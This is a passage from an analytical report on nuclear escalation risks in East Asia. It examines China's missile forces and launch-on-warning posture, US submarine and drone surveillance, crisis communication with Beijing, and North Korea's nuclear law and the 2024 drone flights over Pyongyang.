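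Most of the growth is in missiles that can reach the United States. China has been building about 350 new silos, 320 of them in three desert fields in the north. The Pentagon says more than 100 of the desert silos already hold missiles. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial satellite companies and saw no widespread loading, though crews could have loaded missiles between pictures. They estimate that China has 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles and that more than 300 of these may have missiles assigned.

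China calls its normal level of readiness "moderate" and keeps most warheads in storage, in regional depots or at a central site in the Qinling mountains. Analysts have described six stages between that routine and a launch. Designated base commanders receive authority to fire only at the fourth stage, and they still need a formal order from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. In April 2026 China told a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that the commission raises the alert level when the country is "under a nuclear threat". China did not define such a threat, and an American hunt for Chinese submarines might count as one.

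The Pentagon believes that China intends to adopt launch on warning. It cites China's silos, which hold solid-fuel missiles that crews can fire quickly; a likely total of five early-warning satellites by early 2025; and military exercises. In a November 2021 drill, a launch battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. Its commander skipped the usual evacuation and ordered the crews to launch from where they were. The Chinese account of the drill does not specify whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear.

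Kristensen and colleagues think China may only want to be able to disperse its missiles and fire them quickly in a crisis, without a standing policy of launching on warning. Xi Jinping has also purged the leadership of the Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles, and is probably reluctant to give it warheads in peacetime. A missile cannot launch on warning while its warhead is in a depot, so a launch-on-warning policy would matter mostly once a crisis had begun. China could then have very little time to react, because a missile fired by a submarine 3,000 km away would arrive in about 13 minutes, according to the formula used for India and Pakistan. A missile from the American mainland would take about half an hour.

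### Two policies with the same exception

China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". In the past, however, Chinese officials have said privately that China could use them first if an enemy attacked its nuclear forces with conventional weapons. The Pentagon thinks China might also respond with nuclear weapons to an attack on its nuclear command system, or to a defeat over Taiwan that endangered the Communist Party's rule. The Pentagon is guessing at a rival's intentions, and Kristensen and colleagues see little evidence that the Chinese government has departed from its promise.

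The United States makes no such promise. Its 2018 policy, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*, allows nuclear use only in "extreme circumstances" to defend the vital interests of the country, its allies and its partners. Those circumstances could include a conventional attack on American nuclear forces or their command and warning systems. In *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby* (2026), the Pentagon's policy chief said in August that he had no change to announce.

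The United States and China might each treat a conventional attack on their nuclear forces as grounds for using nuclear weapons. In a war over Taiwan, each would have good military reasons to attack some of the other's radars, missiles and bases that serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

For decades, American planners have pursued "damage limitation", the ability to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can launch them. In the terms used earlier, they want F, the loss after striking first, to be much smaller than S. *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Arms Control Association, 2026) argues that this gives Russia and China a reason to launch sooner in a crisis. A Pentagon review now under way will reportedly give damage limitation less weight. Colby has also come close to accepting that neither the United States nor China can disarm the other, according to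 *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026). China has long asked Washington to recognise this.

But the review will also recommend more options for limited nuclear use, probably with shorter-range, lower-yield weapons. In a 2022 report, Colby and a co-author recommended planning limited nuclear strikes on Chinese troops and defence industry. Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, says that more such weapons would make an enemy less willing to use its own. They might deter a Chinese leader from a nuclear strike on a fleet, but they would also give that leader more reason to fear that the United States would use nuclear weapons first if it were losing.

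### Treaty allies, and Taiwan without a treaty

The United States has defence treaties with Japan, South Korea, the Philippines and Australia. Its treaty with Japan dates from 1960, and successive American governments have said it covers the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims. Roughly 55,000 American troops are stationed in Japan, many of them on Okinawa, which is closer to Taiwan than to Tokyo.

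The nuclear part of these commitments has become less explicit. CSIS's *Trump’s New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* notes that the 2026 National Defense Strategy contains no explicit commitment to extend deterrence to allies. Colby nonetheless said in August that the United States must provide a "capable and credible extended deterrent". The omission therefore doesn't amount to a withdrawal, but it does give allies and China reason to wonder how firm the commitment is.

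Taiwan has no defense treaty with the United States. An American law of 1979 provides for sales of defensive weapons to the island and treats any use of force against it as a matter of grave concern, but leaves open whether American forces would fight. This policy, known as strategic ambiguity, is meant to discourage both a Chinese invasion and a Taiwanese declaration of independence. It also means that Chinese planners would have to decide on the first day of a war whether to strike American bases in Japan. Striking them would bring in the United States and Japan, which might otherwise have stayed out, but if China spares the bases, its forces may face aircraft from them a day later. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, made sparing the bases look less attractive by saying that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal condition for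 Japanese forces to fight alongside an ally.

### Listening for submarines

China's six missile submarines share their main base, Longpo on the island of Hainan, with several attack submarines. In a war over Taiwan the attack submarines would threaten American carriers, so the US Navy would want to find every submarine that left Hainan. Western officials said privately in 2019 that the United States, Japan, Australia and Britain were already trying to track the missile submarines as if they were fully armed.

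Suppose that in the first week of a war the United States puts a line of underwater drones outside Hainan to protect its carriers. Chinese escort ships find several of them. Two days later a Chinese missile submarine fails to report. It may have had an accident, an American crew may have mistaken it for an attack submarine, or the United States may have begun to destroy China's nuclear forces. The Central Military Commission cannot tell which, so it raises the alert level. Trucks carry warheads to launchers, and the launchers leave their garrisons. American satellites detect the movement, and Washington has to judge whether China is protecting its missiles or preparing to fire them. Both sides have acted reasonably, but each now thinks a nuclear attack is more likely than it did a week before.

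Such a hunt is plausible because the submarines are noisy. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that the first boats of this class were about 100 times louder than the quietest Russian and American ones. Sound that spreads evenly in all directions weakens with the square of the distance, so a source 100 times louder can be heard ten times as far away, and a single sensor covers 100 times the area. China has since built two quieter boats and is building more.

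Even so, submarines are hard to detect. Merchant ships, waves and snapping shrimp drown them out, and sound bends towards colder water, which leaves zones where even a nearby sensor detects nothing. Software can pick out the steady tones of machinery better than a tired operator can, but it has few recordings of submarines behaving as they would in wartime. A field of 300 sensors would raise more than 40 false alarms a day if each raised one a week, and would cover less than 3% of the South China Sea if each could detect a submarine 10 km away.

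The drones also have trouble keeping up with submarines and reporting what they hear. An underwater glider, which moves by changing its buoyancy, travels at about 1 km/h, too slow to follow a submarine. Radio barely penetrates seawater, and an acoustic modem carries only a few kilobits a second over a few kilometres, so a glider normally has to surface to report by satellite. If it surfaces every six hours, a submarine moving at 10 km/h could be up to 60 km away by the time the glider reports, somewhere in an area of about 11,000 square kilometres. Onboard AI helps by letting the glider send a short message saying what it heard instead of the whole recording. Something faster then has to take over. In 2016 the Pentagon's research agency launched Sea Hunter, a 40-metre crewless ship, to trail submarines for weeks at a time. But it sails on the surface, where Chinese escorts could sink it.

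In a war, China would probably keep its missile submarines in a "bastion", an area of sea that its own ships and aircraft protect, in either the South China Sea or the Bohai Sea near Beijing. The submarines would have their best chance of surviving there, but they could hit fewer targets. China's newest submarine-launched missile, the JL-3, cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea and can reach only its north-west from the Bohai.

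China also depends on these boats less than the other established nuclear powers depend on theirs. On 8 March 2026 satellite images showed all six in port. Chinese leaders would know that losing one would barely reduce the damage China could do to the United States. The loss would be dangerous because of what they would conclude about American intentions.

### The glider China seized in 2016

On 15 December 2016 an American survey ship, the *Bowditch*, was recovering two underwater gliders about 90 km off the Philippines when a Chinese navy ship that had been following it sent out a small boat and took one of them. The Americans radioed to ask for it back, but the Chinese ship sailed away. The Pentagon said the glider was American government property and had been collecting unclassified data. China's defence ministry said its sailors had found an unidentified device and examined it in case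 it endangered shipping.

While the two militaries negotiated, Donald Trump, then president-elect, suggested that China keep the glider. On 20 December China handed it over to an American destroyer near the site of the seizure.

The glider cost only about $150,000, and China could return it without admitting fault because it had claimed not to know what the object was. The glider measured temperature and salinity, which determine how sound bends underwater and therefore where a submarine can hide. The Pentagon did not say that this glider was helping to hunt submarines, and oceanographers use the same instruments, so China could not have determined its purpose by opening it up. If a similar glider appeared outside Hainan during a war, China would face the same uncertainty with much more at stake. Chinese sailors would presumably destroy it, which would be safer than letting it operate and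 would kill nobody.

### Missiles that move by road

In a conventional war, American forces would want to destroy the DF-26 more than any other Chinese missile. It travels on a truck and can fly about 4,000 km, far enough to hit Guam, and one version attacks ships. China has about 300 launchers for it, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about 100 nuclear warheads are assigned to the same force. At least one brigade, at Korla in the far west, reportedly trains for both nuclear and conventional strikes. Some sources say crews can swap warheads quickly in the field, but nuclear warheads need special equipment and personnel, which probably makes swapping harder than those sources suggest.

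If a third of the launchers had a nuclear role and looked like the others, an attack on ten of them would have less than a 2% chance of missing all the nuclear ones, since (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.017. China may base the nuclear launchers separately. American planners would then have a chance to avoid them, but only if they knew the launchers' locations.

A Chinese DF-26 missile flying toward Guam looks the same on radar whatever its warhead, and Kristensen and colleagues warn that the United States, too, might mistake a conventional attack for a nuclear one. The United States would have good reason to wait and see, because even a nuclear strike on Guam would leave American submarines and silos untouched.

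Chinese launchers, like Indian ones, can move between satellite passes, but the satellites must search a larger country with far more traffic. Suppose that 100 launchers are on the roads among 200,000 heavy lorries, and that software recognises 95% of the launchers and mistakes one lorry in a thousand for a launcher. It will report 95 launchers and 200 lorries, so only about a third of its targets are real. Adding 200 decoys that the software identifies as launchers 95% of the time would cut the share to about a fifth. A second look with a different sensor, such as radar, would remove many of the false targets, but it takes time. A cruise missile fired from 1,500 km away needs about an hour and forty minutes to arrive, during which a launcher can drive more than 60 km. The missile would need new coordinates in flight, over a link that China would be jamming.

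Depending on satellites in this way also gives an enemy a reason to attack them early. Johnson discusses this as the "capability/vulnerability paradox", in which both sides are tempted to strike first when one relies on a resource that the other can attack. China would want to blind the satellites that find its launchers. If it also damaged those that warn of nuclear attack, its actions would come close to falling under the exception in American policy.

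China's intercontinental missiles are much safer from attack than the DF-26. Kristensen and colleagues believe that even a large nuclear power could not prevent retaliation by launchers in tunnels scattered across vast mountain areas. The desert silos are fixed, but they are beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles and about 3 km apart. The United States would need 700 nuclear warheads to attack all 350 new silos with two each, out of the roughly 1,800 that the Arms Control Association counts as promptly deliverable. A conventional campaign against the DF-26 would therefore look quite different from an attempt to disarm China, at least to a calm observer with working sensors.

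Two things could make Chinese leaders less calm. First, American intelligence reported in 2024 that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not open properly. China seems to have repaired them, but leaders who have discovered one such fault may suspect others. Second, a conventional campaign could destroy most of the regional nuclear force while leaving the intercontinental missiles alone. China would then have few nuclear options short of attacking the American mainland, so a leader who wanted a smaller strike would have to launch it early. China's build-up alarms Washington, but Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a larger arsenal may make Chinese leaders less worried about losing it and so less likely to overreact.

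### Massed drones around Taiwan

In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" to delay an invasion for a month while other forces arrived. The Pentagon had promised in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it reportedly had only hundreds by the deadline. Taiwan announced plans in 2025 to buy about 50,000 drones. Saalman lists a reconnaissance drone, a stealthy combat drone, an armed unmanned boat and underwater vehicles among the Chinese systems that use autonomy.

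Most of these drones could not reach a nuclear force. The strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, farther than small drones usually fly. Their main targets would be landing ships. Longer-range weapons matter more. Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, a loitering munition that homes in on radars, has a reported range of 1,000 km, and a newly expanded DF-26 base in Anhui province is about 700 km from Taipei.

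Escalation could begin when Taiwanese and American forces use loitering munitions against the coastal radars and jammers that protect China's invasion fleet. According to a report that Saalman cites, China is thought to be building a network of radars and satellites to help its leaders make nuclear decisions, with command posts in each theatre that collect and distribute the data. The post that runs the invasion may therefore also handle warnings of a nuclear attack. As radars and links fail, China would lose sight of low-flying aircraft and cruise missiles while American bombers are in the air. Its leaders would have to decide whether the attacks were meant to clear a path to the landing beaches or to China's missile bases.

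China could create the same problem for the United States. A large American-built radar on a mountain in northern Taiwan can follow missiles thousands of kilometres into China, and Taiwan reportedly shares its data with the United States. China would almost certainly attack the radar on the first day of a war to protect its missile strikes. The United States also has satellites that detect launches, so it could treat the loss as part of the battle for Taiwan. Losing bombers on Guam would be more serious. Kristensen and Korda count only 65 nuclear-capable American bombers, and the air force would want many of them for conventional strikes on ships.

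Software would be poor at avoiding targets tied to China's nuclear forces. A radar-seeking munition can identify the model of a radar but not what the radar is protecting. If the drone sent back video, a person could check the target. But 1,000 drones sending video at a modest 2 megabits a second each would need 2 gigabits a second in total, far more than a jammed battlefield network is likely to carry. Commanders would have to rely on software aboard the drones, or on a list of forbidden targets prepared before the war using whatever they knew about China's nuclear command system.

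The same limits help China's forces survive. Jamming and strong winds would bring down many drones, decoy transmitters would draw off others, and the warheads of those that got through would be too small to damage a silo or a deep tunnel. China's command arrangements also offer some protection. In a nuclear campaign, according to the same report, orders would most likely go directly from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint command running the war. Some command posts are underground, on trucks or in aircraft. Drones could therefore make it harder for Beijing to follow the war without destroying its ability to retaliate.

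### Drone encounters near Taiwan and Japan

In peacetime, Chinese drones have tested how Taiwan and Japan respond. In August 2022, civilian drones from the Chinese coast began filming Taiwanese soldiers on small islands near the port of Xiamen, and the soldiers threw stones at one. China's foreign ministry said there was nothing surprising about Chinese drones flying over Chinese territory. Taiwan fired warning shots, and on 1 September it shot a drone down. China accused Taiwan of stirring up tension and did not retaliate.

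A month later Taiwan's defence minister said that Taiwan would regard any aircraft or drone entering its territorial airspace as a first strike. In January 2026 a Chinese military drone flew over Pratas, a small Taiwanese-held island in the South China Sea, for several minutes, out of reach of the garrison's weapons. Taiwan broadcast warnings, the drone left, and China called the flight lawful training. Taiwan had good reason not to start a war over a brief surveillance flight, but it let China cross a threshold it had announced, which gives China less reason to believe the next threshold Taiwan announces.

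Japan regularly sends fighters to watch Chinese drones that fly through the roughly 110 km gap between Taiwan and Yonaguni, Japan's westernmost island. It did so again in November 2025, during the dispute over Takaichi's remarks. The drone usually flies on, and Japan publishes a map of its route. In 2023 Japan relaxed its rules so that pilots could fire on unmanned aircraft in Japanese airspace even when nobody's life was in danger. Because the drones carry no crew, a collision would endanger only the Japanese pilots.

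### Getting through to Beijing

The two presidents have had a hotline since 1998 and the defence ministries since 2008, but China has often declined to talk in a crisis. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call for a week. When an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001, the American ambassador spent many hours trying to reach a Chinese official with authority. In February 2023 China refused a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

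China also cut off direct military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) describes how the talks resumed. Sarah Beran, then the top White House official for China, tested ideas in unofficial meetings between experts before taking them into formal negotiations. Joe Biden and Xi agreed to restore the talks in November 2023. A year later they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The retired American general Jack Shanahan credits that agreement to years of unofficial dialogue.

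Some of this silence is deliberate. Chinese officials want to discourage American forces from operating near China, and have argued that better crisis communication would make those operations safer. Officials in Beijing may also need hours to get permission to speak. But China has answered when it feared an attack. In October 2020 and January 2021 the top American officer, General Mark Milley, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to assure him that the United States was not about to strike, and Li took both calls. China also notified Washington before it tested an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in September 2024. This record suggests that China withholds contact to punish the United States in disputes it considers safe. The record is weak evidence of what Beijing would do if nuclear war seemed close.

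Contact improved during 2026. Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Paparo met General Yang Zhibin, who commands the Chinese forces facing Taiwan, in Canada in late summer. These were the first such in-person talks in two years, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2–3 November, led by a Chinese senior colonel and a Pentagon director for China.

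Progress then slowed. Kommersant's *SCMP*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported on 16 November that China was keen on the memorandum but that the Pentagon, White House and State Department disagreed about how much it should cover. Experts told the Hong Kong newspaper that the existing arrangements suit only tactical incidents, such as collisions at sea or in the air. The main forum for such incidents is a maritime safety meeting. At its November 2025 session in Hawaii, the two navies reviewed typical encounters between their ships and aircraft, according to 24 Chasa's *САЩ и Китай проведоха преговори за морска сигурност в Хавай*. The forum could probably settle another case like that of the glider in 2016, but it was not designed to deal with a missing submarine.

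The September summit also produced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The American text refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text refers to AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open its technology to China (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are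 Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Such a channel could be useful if a drone boat rammed a Chinese ship because its software failed, provided that both governments counted the collision as an AI incident. In a submarine hunt, Washington's most useful message to Beijing would be that it believes it is following an attack submarine. An American commander would be reluctant to send that message because it would reveal what the sensors could detect.

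## The Korean Peninsula: North Korea against an allied South

North Korea is the only state on the Korean Peninsula with nuclear weapons, but it is weaker in most other respects. South Korea has a far larger economy, a modern air force and a defence treaty with the United States, which keeps about 28,500 troops in the country. The Korean War stopped in 1953 with an armistice but no peace treaty, and the two armies still face each other across a demilitarised zone that is four kilometres wide and less than 50 km from Seoul. A ballistic missile fired from Pyongyang would reach Seoul in a little over three minutes, according to the formula used for India and Pakistan.

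### A small arsenal and a borrowed one

Han (2026), in *North Korea’s Nuclear Doctrine*, estimates that the North had roughly 60 to 100 nuclear weapons in July 2026 and could make material for another 7 to 18 a year. Its long-range missiles threaten American cities, which could make Washington hesitate to join a war. Its shorter-range missiles threaten the airfields, ports and command posts that American reinforcements would need, and its forces have practised simulated nuclear strikes on such targets.

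South Korea has no nuclear weapons. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, and the United States removed its last nuclear weapons from the peninsula in 1991. The South now depends on American extended deterrence. Since 2023, a Nuclear Consultative Group of officials from both countries has planned how South Korean conventional forces would support an American nuclear operation, though the American president alone decides whether to launch. Han wants the alliance to go further and adopt what he calls integrated nuclear sharing.

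In August 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to "substantially reduce" a major joint exercise, citing his good relationship with North Korean leader Kim Jong-un. The exercise ended six days early, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea says its recent live-fire drill demonstrated 'huge destructive power'* (2026), and the North dismissed the gesture.

South Korea also has plans that use only its own conventional weapons. Under "Kill Chain", it would destroy the North's missile launchers once a nuclear attack seemed imminent. It would use missile defences to try to stop any missiles the North still fired. Under "Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation", the South would answer an attack by striking the leadership in Pyongyang.

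These plans complicate South Korea's alliance with the United States. South Korea commands its own forces in peacetime, so it could in principle order a Kill Chain strike that the United States did not want, and North Korea's nuclear response might hit American bases.

### What the law orders if Kim is attacked

North Korea's parliament passed its current nuclear law on 8 September 2022. The law sets five conditions for nuclear use, and CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* lists most of them. The North may use nuclear weapons if an enemy launches, or is about to launch, an attack with weapons of mass destruction, a strike by any means on its leadership or nuclear command, or a lethal attack on important strategic targets. It may also use them to keep a war from expanding and seize the initiative, or in a catastrophic crisis that threatens the state or its people.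 Davenport (2022) notes in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* that conditions this vague would permit a pre-emptive nuclear strike, even on a country without nuclear weapons.

A separate clause covers decapitation, an attack meant to kill a country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. If a hostile attack places the nuclear command system "in danger", "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. In 19FortyFive's *North Korea Showcases to the World Its Dangerous Nuclear Weapons Strategy*, the analyst Ankit Panda interpreted this as a warning to Washington and Seoul that they would still face retaliation if they killed Kim.

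"Automatically" probably means that officers would carry out standing orders set in the advance plan, since no public evidence suggests that North Korea has a computer that can launch missiles by itself. Those officers would have to judge whether the command system was in danger, and in a conventional war jamming or a power cut could silence a headquarters as completely as an attack on Kim. If ten launch units each had an independent 1% chance of mistaking such a failure for decapitation, the chance that at least one would make the mistake would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%.

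The law also requires the nuclear forces to be ready to launch on order in any circumstances. According to APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, this implies a higher alert level than most small and medium nuclear powers keep. Outsiders do not know whether the North keeps warheads on its missiles.

In March 2026 North Korea revised its constitution. Article 89 now gives command of the nuclear forces to Kim Jong Un, as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, and states that he "may also delegate authority" to the state's nuclear command organisation to use them. South Korea's government released the text in May, and the North published it in November, as Reddy reported in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (2026).

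Analysts disagree about how much this changes. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) treats it as a possible step towards looser control, which the North may need as it spreads its weapons over more launchers in remote places. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says the constitutional article very probably just makes public a plan that has existed for years. The 2022 law supports 38 North's view, because a strike after Kim's death always required somebody else to order it.

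Some press coverage in May confused the two texts. The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed*, for example, presented the automatic-strike clause from 2022 as part of the new revision. It quoted the historian Andrei Lankov, who called Iran "the wake-up call". The United States seized Venezuela's president on 3 January, and Iran's supreme leader died in the first American and Israeli strikes on 28 February, less than a month before the North's parliament met. Those events may explain why Kim put delegation into the constitution, but they cannot explain the earlier clause.

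### Why a leaflet drone could look like the start of an attack on Kim

A small drone that reaches Pyongyang shows that there is a route through the air defences. Its camera can record guard posts and entrances, and it can expose radars, as India's decoys did in 2025. This information would help anyone planning to kill Kim. The drone could also carry a small bomb as easily as leaflets, and nobody on the ground can tell which it is carrying until it releases its load.

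The North's poor view of its own skies adds to the problem. A government that learns of a drone only when leaflets start falling has to wonder what else it has missed. Mountains block some of the North's ground radars. In March 2025 it unveiled an early-warning aircraft that could help fill the gaps, but according to RBC-Ukraine's *Військова революція в КНДР* (2025), the South Korean military thought the aircraft was probably easy to intercept.

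North Korean officers also have reason to take the threat of a decapitation strike seriously. South Korea has announced a plan to strike their leaders, and an Israeli air strike killed the head of the Lebanese group Hezbollah on 27 September 2024, six days before the first of the flights over Pyongyang. North Korea's 2022 law permits nuclear use even if an attack on the leadership is only imminent.

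Still, a lone leaflet drone is poor preparation for an assassination. It exposes a workable route to the defenders and puts them on alert, which a real planner would try hard to avoid. Killing a leader in a deep bunker would also take heavy missiles and good information about which bunker he was in. The same flight would be much more alarming after a war had begun, or if the North had seen South Korean missile units leave their bases that morning.

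### From Seoul in 2022 to Pyongyang in 2024

On 26 December 2022 five North Korean drones crossed the border. One flew over northern Seoul and entered the edge of the no-fly zone around the president's office. The South Korean military at first denied that the drone had entered the zone, then admitted it ten days later. The South sent up fighters and helicopters and fired about 100 rounds without hitting anything, and one of its light attack aircraft crashed on take-off. The South also sent reconnaissance drones into the North the same day. President Yoon Suk Yeol then told the military to send two or three drones north for every one that came south.

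North Korea never publicly acknowledged the flights, so outsiders don't know who ordered them. It is hard to imagine a North Korean officer sending a drone to Seoul without approval from the top. The hotlines between the two Koreas still worked then, but there is no public record that either side used them to discuss the drones. The American-led UN Command, which supervises the armistice, later found that both Koreas had violated it.

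In October 2024 North Korea accused the South of flying drones over Pyongyang three times to drop propaganda leaflets. It displayed a crashed drone, told artillery brigades near the border to be ready to fire, and threatened to retaliate if the flights happened again, but no shooting followed. South Korea's defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, vaguely denied the flights, and his ministry then would neither confirm nor deny them.

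Much more is known about who ordered these flights, because Yoon declared martial law two months later and lost office for it. Prosecutors indicted him over the drones in November 2025. On 12 June 2026 a Seoul court sentenced both him and Kim Yong-hyun to 30 years in prison, according to KIOS's *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights* (2026). The judges concluded that the two men wanted to provoke the North into an armed attack, which would have given Yoon an emergency with which to justify martial law.

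*Yoon convicted in North Korea drone case* (Yeo, 2026) reports that Kim Yong-hyun directed the mission and that the head of military counterintelligence, who received 15 years, helped to hide it. Yoon's lawyers argued that nobody had briefed him, and that the flights were a legitimate response to the thousands of rubbish-carrying balloons the North had sent over earlier that year. The court held that the operation could not have gone ahead without his approval and that it had harmed the South's own military interests. *Ex-President Yoon sentenced to 30 years over N. Korea drone operation* (Choi) reports that prosecutors had argued the North could learn about the drones' equipment and flight routes from the wreckage.

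If the court is right, the North correctly suspected that the South was trying to start a fight, so the usual remedies for misunderstanding would have been useless. The North had also stopped answering the inter-Korean hotlines by then. Even if it had answered, the South Korean officer on the line would have lied or, more likely, not known the truth. It was lucky that the North responded only with threats, because even a limited artillery barrage could have drawn in the United States. There is no public evidence that Washington knew of the plan.

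### Flights by civilians

In January 2026 the North complained that more drones had crossed from the South, in September 2025 and again on 4 January. Seoul traced them to South Korean civilians, and no government is known to have been involved. One man told a television station that he had wanted to measure pollution from a uranium plant at Pyongsan, which would make this another case of a drone near a nuclear site.

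This incident ended better than the earlier ones. Unification Minister Chung Dong-young expressed regret in February, and Kim Yo-jong, the North Korean leader's sister, called that "sensible behavior" while demanding steps to prevent a repeat. Chung then promised heavier penalties for unauthorised flights, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *South to seek to reinstate 2018 inter-Korean military pact* (2026). The two governments handled the dispute through public statements, which was adequate for a dispute that could wait a month.

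It also helped that the new president, Lee Jae Myung, wanted better relations and was willing to apologise for Yoon's flights too. The North had less reason to suspect a plot than a year or so earlier, though a private citizen's drone looks much the same on radar as a military one.

### What North Korea showed in 2026, and what it claimed

On 12 September 2026 North Korea held what its state media called a "joint firepower attack drill". Five army units took part, with attack drones, cruise and ballistic missiles, and large rocket launchers (The Straits Times' *North Korea held live-fire drills involving artillery and missiles, KCNA says* (2026)). Mint described the drill as the North's first to combine attack drones with nuclear-capable missiles. State media also said the troops practised using an integrated weapons control system.

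South Korea's military confirmed part of this. It detected several short-range ballistic missiles launched from near Wonsan, on the east coast, that flew about 250 km, far enough to reach American bases in the South. It did not confirm that the drones and missiles had arrived together or that one system had controlled them.

Such an attack would be hard to time. A propeller drone flying at 150 km/h would take about 80 minutes to cover the 200 km from Pyongyang to Seoul, so the North would have to launch its drones more than an hour before its missiles. If the South spotted the drones, it would have that hour to decide whether nuclear missiles were coming next, and under Kill Chain it would be tempted to attack the launchers in the meantime. As with China's DF-26, radar would not show whether the warheads were nuclear.

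In late October Kim attended an exhibition of more than 30 types of drone. Some copied the shape of the American Global Hawk and Reaper, and a tailless jet resembled China's stealthy GJ-11. State media claimed that the weapons on show had hit an island target with 100% accuracy.

The tailless jet is the least convincing exhibit. A drone of that size needs a powerful, durable engine, and Segye Ilbo's *북한 스텔스 무인기까지 공개* (2026) could not establish whether it was a flyable prototype or a mock-up. Analysts cited in 24 Kanal's *Кім Чен Ин показав нові ударні дрони* (2026) see no evidence that it has flown. The hundreds of small quadcopters on racks deserve more attention. They apparently trail an optical fibre back to the operator, which makes them immune to radio jamming, and the North could produce them cheaply. The number on display suggests mass production but doesn't show the rate. Their range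 is probably a few tens of kilometres, so they would threaten South Korean guard posts and armour far more than any command bunker.

Kim has pushed for AI as well as drones. He ordered mass production of attack drones in November 2024, watched tests of versions said to carry AI in March 2025, and called AI a top priority that September. AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026) reports that he said at the exhibition that high-level AI in unmanned weapons should also be a top priority. The photographs show a drone hitting a vehicle, but not whether software or a person guided it.

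In *North Korea’s AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, the political scientist Kim Sang-bae judges that the North lacks the chips, data and electricity to build leading models. It reportedly uses older graphics processors for tasks such as analysing reconnaissance images and tracking targets. That is plausible, since recognising a tank in a video takes little computing power, and the North can start from free software. Its troops have also seen how Russia uses drones in Ukraine.

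South Korea plans to have 20,000 cheap drones by 2030, but a defence official called its delays in drones and AI a serious problem (Segye Ilbo, *‘드론 전력 우위’ 자랑한 김정은*, 2026). In November it launched a drone development agency that replaced the Drone Operations Command, which had flown the missions over Pyongyang (Park, *Seoul launches new drone development agency to counter North Korean advances*, 2026).

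### Do Southern precision weapons deter the North or hurry it?

South Korea's threat to hit Kim's headquarters with conventional missiles could help deter him from using a nuclear weapon. He may find that threat easier to believe than an American threat of nuclear retaliation, because an American president would have to decide whether to risk an American city, while South Korea could strike without facing that choice. Better sensors could also reassure the South when tensions are high by showing that the North's launchers had stayed in their tunnels.

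South Koreans once assumed that their lead in AI could offset the North's nuclear weapons, but Kim Sang-bae describes how this hope has weakened. If the North came to see that lead as a serious threat to the survival of its arsenal, he argues, it might act first, possibly with nuclear weapons. APLN made a similar point about the two sides' doctrines in 2022. Each side plans to strike when it thinks the other is about to, so each has to react to the other's preparations.

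South Korea's Massive Punishment plan gives Kim a reason to hold back, because it takes effect only if he attacks. Under Kill Chain, holding back might not protect him, because the South could strike in the mistaken belief that he was about to fire. Both plans rely on many of the same missiles, so he cannot tell from the South's weapons which plan it will follow.

AI could make Kill Chain a good deal more credible. Suppose a launcher leaves its tunnel e minutes before it fires, analysts need a minutes to recognise it, and the Southern missile flies for f minutes. A sensor must then catch the launcher in its first e − a − f minutes outside. If the sensor looks every i minutes, the chance of catching it in time is

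(e − a − f)/i,

up to a maximum of 1. Take 20 minutes outside and a four-minute flight:

| | Analysis takes 10 minutes | Analysis takes 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| A look every 2 hours | 5% | 12.5% |
| A look every 10 minutes | 60% | 100% |

Faster software does little to help strike launchers when sensors collect images only rarely. Combined with frequent imaging, it could in theory change the outcome. The figures are invented, and they assume that the software detects every launcher and never mistakes a decoy for one, and that every missile hits.

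Even a very effective strike would leave the South exposed. If each launcher's survival is independent of the others', as in the earlier calculation, a 95% chance of destroying each of 60 nuclear launchers gives less than a 5% chance of destroying them all. On average three would survive, and their missiles could reach Seoul in perhaps three minutes. No sensible South Korean president would accept those odds in peacetime, but one who was sure that the North was about to launch anyway might well do so.

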